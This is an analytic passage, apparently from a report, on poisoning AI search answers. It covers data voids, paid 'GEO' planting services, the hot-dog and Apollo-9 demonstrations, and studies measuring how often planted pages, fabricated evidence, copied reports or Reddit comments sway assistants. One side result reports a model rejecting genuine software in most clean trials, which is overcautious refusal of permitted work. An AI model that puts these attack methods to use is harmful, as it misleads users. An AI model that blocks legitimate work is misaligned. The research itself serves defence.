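TrustRAG, the defence that worked best against CamoDocs, discards passages that cluster suspiciously or contradict what the model learned from its training data. Jung and colleagues also tested it with no attack under way, using NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that could not have been in any model's training data. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A filter that relies on what the model learned in training is least useful for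 new or obscure subjects, which are also the easiest to attack.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested edits to real web pages. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 search for recommendations, saved the resulting pages, edited one, and gave the whole set back to the model in the same order. The edits moved the target business to first place in 62 of 124 trials, with up to 20 attempts per trial.

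The model received the edited page every time, so the chance of retrieval was 1 by design. Caville and colleagues say they did not test whether such edits would still reach the model through a live search. They also cite research in which attacks that worked when researchers gave the text directly to the model could fail when the text first had to pass through retrieval and reranking.

### What gets a page returned on the open web

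Search engines rank pages partly by signals their authors don't fully control, such as links from other websites. A new domain starts with few such signals, so it is often easier for an attacker to post on a large platform that search engines already index. According to the *21st Century Economic Herald*, a Chinese newspaper cited in China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), the models easiest to manipulate draw heavily on Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao, where almost anyone can publish. Forum pages that keep appearing in different searches offer a similar advantage.

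The page also has to match the query that the model writes. Attackers can't see that query in advance, but many questions have predictable wording, especially those asking for the best product of some kind. A boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a GEO firm and appeared at the top when users asked AI assistants to recommend boiler brands, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The firm used AI to write articles around the target keywords and posted them through thousands of accounts.

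Recent pages have an advantage on some questions because assistants tend to search for things that may have changed, but the advantage wears off. A GEO seller named Wang told Chinese state television (CCTV) that AI platforms update their algorithms every week, so he has to keep publishing for his clients, according to the programme's text in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*. Wang makes money from repeat orders, so he has a reason to say this, but Chen and Koudas also found that a page's citations changed considerably over ten weeks.

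Software must also be able to read the page. When Caville and colleagues fetched pages with Anthropic's tool, it returned the page's metadata, which readers don't normally see, followed by the body as simply formatted text. Such a tool may miss text that a script loads, as Common Crawl did on many Glassbridge pages.

Even if an attacker does all this well, better pages may still outrank the planted one. The simplest way around that is to choose a subject with few such pages.

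### Data voids

Some data voids exist because so few people care about a subject that no one has written a reliable page on it. Others are temporary. In the first hours after an attack or a natural disaster, people search for details that reporters haven't confirmed, and whoever publishes first has little competition. A subject can also be well covered in English but barely covered in another language, so an assistant that searches in the user's language may find few reliable pages.

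An attacker can also create a data void by inventing a name or an event. Nobody else has written about an invented product, so the attacker's page is the only close match for its name. No reliable page contradicts it, and the model learned nothing about the product in training.

The drawback is that nobody searches for an invented name until they have heard it. In the earlier calculation, *r* may be close to 1, but *N*, the number of people asking, is close to zero. The attacker can advertise the name, or slip the invented product into answers to a question that people already ask, such as which fitness tracker to buy. In the second case, the invented product has to compete with real ones again.

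News publishers can make data voids worse without meaning to. Many block AI companies' crawlers because they don't want to give their reporting away, while the operators of propaganda sites such as the Pravda network's want crawlers to read everything. Suppose eight news reports, each on a different site, and two planted pages cover an event. If five of the news sites block an assistant's crawler, the planted pages' share of what the crawler can read rises from 20% to 40%.

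How much blocking affects answers depends on which crawlers the publisher blocks. If a developer uses separate crawlers for training and for search, a site can block the training crawler and still appear in search results. An assistant that uses an outside search engine may also get a headline and snippet even when it can't open the article.

### The hot-dog championship

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easy it is to fill a data void. A search specialist, Lily Ray, had told him that people were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing blog posts. He wrote a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

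The page ranked Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said he filled the rest of the list with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. The site did not get much traffic.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated the ranking too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either better at detecting false information or slower to pick it up. Another possible explanation is that Claude's search never returned the page.

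Germain also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him, Scientific American's host searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview named two of his invented officers.

Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, tried the same trick and failed. She published an article that put her first after a supposed later contest, but the AI tool she tried still named Germain. Germain thinks this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, one page was enough when nobody else had written on the subject, but not once a handful of other pages existed. His explanation also implies that debunking a false claim can help it by giving search engines more pages that mention it.

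International news coverage explaining that the claim was false eventually corrected the answers, but most planted claims get no such coverage. When Gizmodo later asked Google the question, the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions, then described Germain's title as fake when pressed for real information.

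### The Apollo-9 fitness tracker

CCTV's demonstration used an invented product and commercial software. The Cipher Brief's summary that chatbots were recommending the Apollo-9 within hours combines two results that CCTV reported separately.

For the annual consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026, an industry insider bought a tool called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on a shopping site. He entered details of a tracker with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and the software wrote more than ten promotional articles with fake user feedback and a first-place rating. It then published two of them through accounts he had set up beforehand, as City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) also describes.

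Two hours later, the insider asked one chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. Its answer, which came from an article he had published that morning, repeated the invented features and concluded that the tracker suited older people and health enthusiasts.

Over the next three days, he published 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". This time he asked chatbots to recommend health trackers without naming the Apollo-9, and two placed it near the top of their lists.

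The question that named the product was much easier to influence because no other page described an Apollo-9. For the general question, the articles had to displace reviews of real trackers. It isn't clear whether the extra articles or the extra time made this possible, since Huanqiu doesn't mention anyone asking a general question after only the first two articles.

CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many it had tried. China Media Project describes the demonstration as staged for the broadcaster and part of a wider state campaign about "AI poisoning". The programme shows that the method can work, but CCTV was making a case against the method and had no reason to draw attention to failures.

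The Star reports that most chatbots had corrected their answers by 19 March. A personal blog by aritang attributes the correction to the publicity, which gave chatbots many new pages calling the Apollo-9 a fake. According to the same blog, a video maker on Bilibili successfully repeated the attack the day after the broadcast, using a different invented product. Marketplace describes a similar case in the United States, where a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

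### What GEO services charge

The Liqing software cost 39.9 yuan (a little over $5), according to aritang, but no other account confirms the price. The company's operator, Li, told CCTV that placing an article on a website costs a few dozen yuan. At 50 yuan each, the 13 Apollo-9 articles would have cost about $95 to place, but the insider avoided that cost by using his own accounts.

Full-service packages cost much more. China Media Project, citing the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone, reports prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that listed companies pay about 50,000 yuan a quarter to shape the answers investors get from chatbots about the companies' earnings. Customers also use these services to plant damaging information about competitors.

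| Service | Price in yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Liqing software | 39.9 | aritang (unconfirmed) |
| Placing one article | a few dozen | Huanqiu |
| Budget package | 299 | aritang |
| Annual contract promising a top-three place | 6,600 | aritang |
| Three-month subscription | 3,600–32,800 | China Media Project |
| Answers about company earnings, per quarter | about 50,000 | Caixin Global |

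These are asking prices, and the promised results are the sellers' own claims. Wang said he could put a client in the top three on any platform and that he had served more than 200 clients in a year. The vendors Caixin Global described guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the client's version.

Such promises can't all be kept when competitors buy the same service, because a top-three list has only three places. Li similarly said that phone brands were fighting over five to ten places in chatbots' answers. Caville and colleagues cite results from the benchmark C-SEO Bench showing that one website's gains from optimisation may not last when several sites optimise at once.

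Competition doesn't seem to have hurt sales. According to The Star, the research firm iiMedia estimated that China's GEO industry was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than a year earlier. That estimate includes legitimate work as well as fabrication.

### Subjects with many pages

The hot-dog contest never took place, so nobody had a reason to publish an accurate account of it. A false claim about a war or a vaccine, by contrast, has to compete with news reports, official pages and encyclopaedia articles. Germain expects chatbots to answer well on subjects such as Plato's ideas, where many sources agree, and worse on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news. Qing Xiao, a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Straits Times that niche topics are easy to manipulate because a system has so little information about them.

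Neither demonstration can show how often the attack works, even for obscure subjects. A trick that worked only 5% of the time would still succeed about once in 20 attempts, and a journalist would be much more likely to write about that success than about the 19 failures. Measuring the rate for a contested subject would mean planting several claims, asking about each in many wordings over several weeks, and recording each time whether the planted page was retrieved.

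Even a heavily covered subject can be vulnerable if few of the pages about it are reliable. Thousands of pages discuss hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, but many come from businesses promoting themselves. Gizmodo reports that AI answers about the best clinics and gold companies came directly from press releases for the companies they ranked highly. A cannabis brand also got AI to say, falsely, that its gummies were "free from side effects".

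## Why models repeat what they retrieve

When a search returns a planted page, the model has to weigh it against what it learned in training and against the other pages. Zou and colleagues' generation condition tests each passage alone, so it leaves out the comparison with other pages. Experiments from 2026 show that models often get both comparisons wrong, and that a model that resists one kind of planted text may repeat another.

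### Retrieved text against trained knowledge

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer unaided, then showed it an answer from outside, such as a calculator's wrong result. Let *q* be the model's probability for an answer before it sees the outside one, and *p* its probability afterwards. For a true answer *t* and a false outside answer *v*, they found that

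$$\frac{p(v)}{p(t)} = \left(\frac{q(v)}{q(t)}\right)^{w} \times E$$

where *E* is the push that the outside answer gives and *w* is the weight the model keeps on its own earlier view. A model that updated by the rules of probability would have *w* = 1. In arithmetic tests, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models measured.

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 90% and the false answer 1%. At *w* = 1, the outside answer would have to multiply the odds by more than 90 to make the false answer more likely than the true one. At *w* = 0.4, a factor of about 6 is enough. The weight was also lower when a tool returned the false value than when a user stated it, and search results usually reach a model as tool output.

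Models can repeat an error even when they are able to spot it. On logic problems, models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to produce an answer themselves. The tests covered calculations and scientific problems, so the exact figures may not apply to web pages about products or politics.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a preprint from a small company, describes a smaller test on news-like claims. The test asked models whether false statements that contradicted well-known facts were true. Without any supporting report, phi4 (a small Microsoft model), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% or 7% of the statements. With three differently worded reports, they accepted 25%, 51% and 31% respectively. Acceptance of genuine updates to known facts rose similarly, from 5% or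 6% to between 28% and 53%. Trained knowledge therefore protects a model against planted claims, but it also makes the model slow to accept real news.

### True pages that answer a different question

Models are more likely to repeat a page that closely matches the question, even if the page answers a slightly different one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues showed in *Lazy Grounding* (2026) that an attacker can exploit this without writing a false sentence. In one of their examples, a user asks which film officially won Best Picture. A page correctly names the film that was first announced as the winner, and the agent gives that film as its answer instead of the official winner.

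The researchers took 100 questions from each of four test sets and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one into a similar-looking question with a different answer. They supplemented the material that three search agents could find with documents that correctly answered the rewritten questions, then asked the agents the original questions. Each agent answered every question three times with the extra documents and three times without them.

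Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and test set. The agents gave the answer to the neighbouring question in 5.0% to 36.3% of runs. On BrowseComp+, one of the four test sets, the extra documents raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%. In at least one case, the model used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

High accuracy on ordinary questions did not predict resistance to planted documents. On XBench, another of the question sets, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 69.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 74.3% without planted documents. With them, Tongyi lost 17.3 points and Gemini lost 3.3. Planted snippets appeared in all 100 runs the team examined for each model, but Tongyi opened a planted document in 74 runs and Gemini in 2, which may explain much of the gap.

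Tongyi also adopted the neighbouring answer more often when the document appeared late in its search (15% of runs) than when it appeared early (9%). A record with a labelled answer field misled it slightly more often (23%) than ordinary prose did (19%). Telling GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported reduced its adoption rate from 20.7% to 14.3%.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could publish accurate pages about its product that match shoppers' questions, even though the product fails one of the shoppers' requirements. Fact-checking wouldn't catch these pages. But the researchers simulated the search, so they did not test whether such a page would rank high enough for a real assistant to find it.

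### Apparent authority and invented evidence

Models give more weight to some kinds of source than others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

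These preferences are sensible if the labels are accurate. But an attacker can invent an institute or a circulation figure, and a model that sees only the text has little to check either against.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, tested how much invented evidence increases a model's support for misleading statements. They collected 729 such statements, including stereotypes and false medical, political and commercial claims. A second model rewrote each one with made-up statistics, case studies and expert-sounding language. GPT-4o then scored how strongly the target models' answers supported the original statement, from 1 (contradicts it) to 10 (fully agrees). Twenty human raters agreed closely with GPT-4o's scores on a sample.

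On direct questions about medical misinformation, GPT-4o's answers scored an average of 2.6 without the attack, 7.6 with it, and 9.0 when a specially trained model did the rewriting. Scores rose similarly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then tested newer models and reasoning models on 33 statements each, scoring any input the provider blocked as 1.

| Model | Average score under attack | Answers scoring 8 or more |
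|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.70 | 33 of 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.45 | 32 of 33 |
| o3-mini | 9.21 | 30 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.85 | 29 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.15 | 23 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.00 | 22 of 33 |

Extra reasoning gave little protection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better mostly because a separate safety filter blocked some of the inputs. When an input got past the filter, the model still endorsed the claim.

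These scores overstate what a planted web page could do. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues put the fabricated text directly into the prompt, told the models to open their answers with it whenever the question was related, and showed them no competing pages. When they supplied the same text as context without the instruction, which is closer to what a search does, the effect was weaker because the models tended to treat the text as something to quote.

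Comparing fabricated evidence with plainer planted text is more useful, because all the planted text came with the same instruction. On false claims about brands, text written by the PoisonedRAG method scored 8.2 and fabricated evidence scored 9.0. On gender stereotypes, the PoisonedRAG text scored only 2.3, while fabricated evidence scored 7.8. Invented statistics therefore seem to matter most for claims that safety training has taught a model to refuse, and a marketer making false claims about a brand probably doesn't need them.

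### Agreement between pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a more realistic search setup. They gave each of 13 models 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The search tool returned ten stored Google results, and in each attack the researchers replaced one to three of them with planted results promoting an invented product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that product or service. No model recommended it in the 572 runs without planted results.

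| Planted material | Results replaced | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text stating a false claim | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the snippet only | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Page posing as an institution or expert | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that agree but don't cite each other | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
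| Official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden factual claims succeeded eight times as often as hidden commands.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted results on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page from the agreeing set, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single official-looking source two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted results up or down the list. An attacker therefore gains more from adding a second website with a different name than from ranking higher in the results.

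The models differed widely in how often they recommended the invented products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none in 264 attacks, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended two, while Gemini 3 Flash recommended them in 31.4% of attacks. Within each company's range, the larger or more expensive model usually did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended them in 12.5% of attacks, compared with none for Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for V4-Pro. But size was a poor guide across companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended them in 21.2% of attacks, more than three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

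Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and apparently relied more on its training. Suspicion also caused false alarms in a side test about installing add-ons for AI agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected real software in 8 of 10 cases with no attack.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also in Yang and colleagues' table, where 29 of its 33 answers strongly supported the false statement. The two results are compatible because the model saw different evidence in each study. In the earlier example, it had at least seven genuine results to compare with the planted ones. In Yang and colleagues' study, it saw no competing evidence, and the false evidence came with an instruction in what looked like the user's own message.

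The prompt and the surrounding software also affect how often the attack succeeds. Telling three of the models to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the attack's success rate for all three, from 17.4% to 6.1% in the best case. Running the models inside OpenClaw, a popular agent program, made Gemini 3 Flash 31.8 percentage points more likely to treat the fake institution as trustworthy, but made the other two models less likely to do so.

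Among the failed attacks that used a chain of citations, 15.0% still shifted the answer substantially towards the attacker's aim without recommending the product. But the average success rate of 13.4% across all attacks measures only how often models adopted planted claims after retrieving them, because the software guaranteed that the first search returned planted results.

### Copies that look like confirmation

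Newspapers often reprint each other's work. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample, most of the copies were news-agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner, and a few were press releases. If an attacker gets one false story into this system, other outlets may therefore copy it without any further work by the attacker.

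To find out whether models treat copies as confirmation, the researchers made up 80 false claims about people who don't exist. They showed models each claim in one or more reports from invented outlets and asked whether it was true. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies labelled as one wire story |
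|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models usually rejected a claim when one report made it, but usually accepted it when that report was copied. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always accepted a claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the four models, and its small rise in acceptance with identical copies could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, which an attacker can arrange by having a language model rewrite the page.

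Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected everything once a note explained that the copies came from one wire story. A single report persuaded it 64% of the time (first column), so three copies of one report should have persuaded it about as often. It also rejected all the true claims that carried the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it took the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

Adding more copies sometimes made the attack less effective. Ten identical reports succeeded 44% of the time against Llama 3.2 and 50% against phi4, well below the rates for three reports.

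Researchers disagree about whether repeated text or the number of apparent sources has more influence on models. Schuster and colleagues used an older style of test, which presents facts in tables and forces a choice between two answers, and had two social media accounts contradict a government source. All 13 models switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even when the same account supplied both copies. They did not switch when a single table carried both accounts' names. For those models, repeated text mattered more than the number of sources. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on Gemini 3 Flash, and in a test by Metales and colleagues, three copies from one outlet never persuaded Llama 3.2.

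*Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) found that paraphrasing evidence made earlier models more receptive to it than adding detail did. On one set of questions, three sentences with paraphrases more than halved a measure of resistance to outside evidence.

### Four pages against two

Suppose a search returns two reliable pages that contradict a claim and four that support it, but the four are copies of one article. Assume the claim starts at even odds and any single page is right 65% of the time. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses the same figure in its tests. Each independent page then multiplies the odds of the position it supports by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

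If each of the six pages counts as a separate source, four support the claim and two oppose it, so the odds of the claim are 1.86² to 1 and its probability is 78%. But the four supporting pages share one origin. If they count as a single source, the odds are 1 to 1.86 and the probability drops to 35%, so the claim is now more likely false than true.

If the model also correctly treats the two contradicting pages as more reliable, each right 90% of the time, they multiply the odds against the claim by 81. The model's estimate of the probability that the claim is true falls to 13% if it counts pages and 2% if it counts origins. Counting pages instead of origins now does little harm. But the attacker can add pages cheaply, and eight copies would be enough to push the estimate back above 50%.

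Software has to recognise which pages are copies before it can count origins. Metales and colleagues found that a standard text-matching tool caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. With three copies of an original, the chance that the tool misses at least one and counts it as a new source is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. With ten copies it is 57%. Three language models each reworded 200 articles, and the tool caught none of the reworded versions, so four reworded pages would count as four origins.

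Comparing the names, dates and figures in two articles detects machine rewrites more reliably than articles that journalists wrote from a shared source. It detected 91% of rewrites by the model phi4, and 74% when phi4 also added invented details. It detected 17% of the journalists' articles, because reporters usually add something of their own.

That addition is also a reason not to dismiss every related page. Four reporters who interview the same witness share the witness's mistakes, but they may correct one another's errors. In Shao and colleagues' model, three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are copies.

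The researchers gave recent models such reports along with the figures needed to calculate the right probability. When the reports' errors were unrelated, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their answers worse. Their answers had been nearly correct without this rule, but both models followed it almost exactly and so ignored useful evidence. The same rule helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were pure copies. So the best current models can handle related evidence when told how closely it is related, but web pages seldom provide that information.

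A model may recognise that two sources share an origin and still treat them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests separately whether a model can tell that two reports describe one clinical trial and whether it still counts the second as independent support. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that models can pass the first kind of test but fail to use what they recognised.

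### What a reader no longer sees

An AI summary removes nearly all the cues that help readers judge a source. Someone who opens a Reddit thread can see who wrote a comment, how old it is and whether the replies mock it. A suspicious website may have clumsy writing, no named author or an advertisement for the product it reviews. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce was recognisable as a joke in its thread, but Google's AI Overview presented it in the same tone as any other cooking tip.

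Citations restore some of the information, but only if readers follow them. A sentence with four links looks better supported than a sentence with one, even if all four pages draw on the same press release. Readers would have to open and compare the pages to discover this, which is work the assistant was supposed to save them.

An answer can warn readers by attributing a claim to its source, such as the company that made it. Yang and colleagues checked for this on 20 topics for each method. With PoisonedRAG text, 70% of answers attributed the planted claim to an outside source and 55% included a disclaimer or an opposing view. With fabricated evidence, only 5% attributed the claim and 10% included a disclaimer or an opposing view, while 65% added new supporting arguments. Again, the fabricated evidence came with an instruction, so ordinary search answers probably keep more attributions.

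*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), from MIT, reports a large preregistered experiment on how much people trust such answers, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four more. For planted claims, the most useful experiment would compare people who read the original page with people who read only a summary of it.

Some clues to the manipulation survive in the model's summary. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate the credibility of answers from 0 to 1 without telling it about the attacks. Answers that recommended the invented product averaged 0.39, and those that did not averaged 0.79. But on consumer technology questions, the models that had written the manipulated answers rated them at 0.61, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers at 0.30. Asking a chatbot to check its own recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for opening the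 sources.

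## Coordinated edits on Wikipedia, Reddit and other shared sites

An attacker can often add text to a Reddit thread or Wikipedia article that already ranks high, which avoids the work of promoting a new website. Searching for the subject a few times beforehand shows which pages keep coming up and are therefore worth editing. In the earlier cost calculation, these pages already have a high *r*, the chance of retrieval. However, the attacker has less control over *T*, the time the text stays in place, because the attacker doesn't own the page and other people can delete the text.

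### One comment, many questions

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this approach in May 2026 and called it WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). The attacker adds a short text to an existing page, but can't influence the search engine, see the agent's prompts or know exactly what a user will ask. The attacker only needs a page that comes up for many versions of a question, unlike in PoisonedRAG, where the attacker knew each question word for word.

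The researchers measure this as recurrence. For a page *u* and a set *Q* of related questions,

$$\rho(u;Q) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ for which the system retrieves } u}{\text{number of questions in } Q}.$$

For example, if an agent retrieves the same thread for 16 of 33 questions about cancelling an internet contract, the thread's recurrence is 0.48. One comment in that thread could reach the agent on almost half of those questions.

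The team ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). The topics included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit and dating apps for divorced men over 50. They chose topics where forum advice is common and manipulation could do harm, so the results don't describe web searches in general.

User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM, which searches most widely, retrieved 163 of these recurring pages, including 48 about cancelling Comcast and one about weight-loss supplements. Co-STORM also retrieved 37 of them, so a single edit to one of those pages could reach both agents. All three agents used the same Google-based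 search service, which probably explains some of the overlap.

Zhang and colleagues used their software, GeoStorm, to alter search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live web. When a search returned the target page, GeoStorm added about 13 words to the page's snippet of roughly 25 words. The added words promoted an invented product or business, such as a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. If no search returned the page, the agent received only unaltered results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reports.

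| Result with one target page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Of those runs, reports naming the invented product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All reports naming the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| All reports citing the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product. The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, is higher because it measures uptake once an agent has been exposed (second row). For STORM, an uptake of 0.486 multiplied by a 0.762 chance of exposure gives an overall rate of about 37%. The citation rates are also higher than the overall rate, but an agent may have cited the altered page for its genuine text.

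Targeting three pages per topic raised STORM's overall rate to 45.8%, and targeting a whole subreddit (a Reddit topic forum) raised it to 51.4%. The subreddit attack had little effect on OmniThink. OmniThink received planted text in 86.4% of runs but named the product in only 20.0% of reports, because it passes on only the passages most similar to each section of the report.

The agents normally saw only snippets from Reddit because the site blocks simple attempts to download its pages. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents complete threads from an archive, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words added at the end. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but with three target pages per topic, 18–31% of all reports named the product.

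Uptake also varied by topic. When agents retrieved planted text about an alternative to AAA's roadside assistance, they named the invented company in 45–100% of reports, compared with 0–30% for the cryptocurrency BananaCoin. The researchers suggest that an unknown towing firm fits easily into a list of local businesses, while models are more likely to treat an unknown cryptocurrency as suspicious. But some topics had only 11 questions, so these percentages come from few runs.

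Parts of the set-up favoured the attacker. The team chose each target page from the agents' own retrieval records, whereas a real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. The team also put the planted words directly into the snippet, but a search engine decides what a snippet includes and could easily leave out a new comment. Finally, the team assumed that the comment was still online. If moderators removed half of such comments before a search engine indexed them, STORM's 37% would fall to about 19%.

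The model matters too, because the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they recommended invented products. An agent built on one of them could do much better than GPT-4o-mini or little better. Changing the model would probably affect recurrence less, because recurrence depends more on the search engine.

### Commercial agents and a fake supplement

The researchers did not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Both products search from their companies' own servers, so a test would have required publishing false text on the live web, which the researchers considered unethical. Instead, they asked both products the same 176 questions and counted how often each cited user-generated content. Gemini's December 2025 preview did so in 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%), including one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited for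 19 questions. OpenAI's agent, running on o4-mini, cited user-generated content in 3 of 748 citations (0.4%).

OpenAI's 0.4% makes its agent look like a harder target than Gemini's, though the agent may still read Reddit pages that it doesn't cite. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* blurred this difference by reporting that 13 words are often enough to manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The experiment showed this only for three open-source research programs.

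After releasing a draft, Zhang and colleagues learned that Reddit forums about supplements were already dealing with this kind of spam, so they added a test using 460 questions from Reddit posts in which people were deciding whether to use compounds with little evidence behind them. They planted an invented compound in the snippets that Co-STORM received. The planted text reached the agent in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%), and the report named the compound in 46 (10%).

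Uptake was 46.5%, close to the main experiment's figure for Co-STORM. The overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and the planted text came up less often. A mention could also be fairly weak. One report said that some users had switched to the invented compound for better energy and recovery.

### Blocking, screening and checking the report

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tried stops the attack without making the reports worse. But they measured very little loss of quality from blocking. When they barred Co-STORM from eight public platforms, it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the reports' average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

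A language model gave those scores, and the researchers argue that they mostly reflect good writing and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible for a question like how to cancel Xfinity, where customers know things that may not be on the company's website, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves small forums and hacked websites unblocked.

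Another defence is to have a language model screen retrieved text for manipulation. Screening only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls an agent makes by 7–11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33–61%. The study does not report how many planted comments the check would catch or how many honest recommendations it would throw out.

Perplexity filters, which discard unpredictable text, performed poorly against the planted comments. They catch attacks that rely on garbled strings of words, but these comments were more predictable than what people normally write on Reddit, so a filter would tend to keep the advertisement and discard real users' comments. The best of three such detectors scored 0.675, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

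The team also checked whether manipulated reports stood out from clean ones. On one measure of similarity, a manipulated report scored 0.86–0.89 against the clean report on the same question, while clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72–0.80 against one another. This is unsurprising, since the manipulated report answered the same question as the clean one and differed mainly in the planted claim. Overall similarity is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation. Looking up each recommended product in other sources might work better, but the team did not test this.

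### Pravda links in Wikipedia

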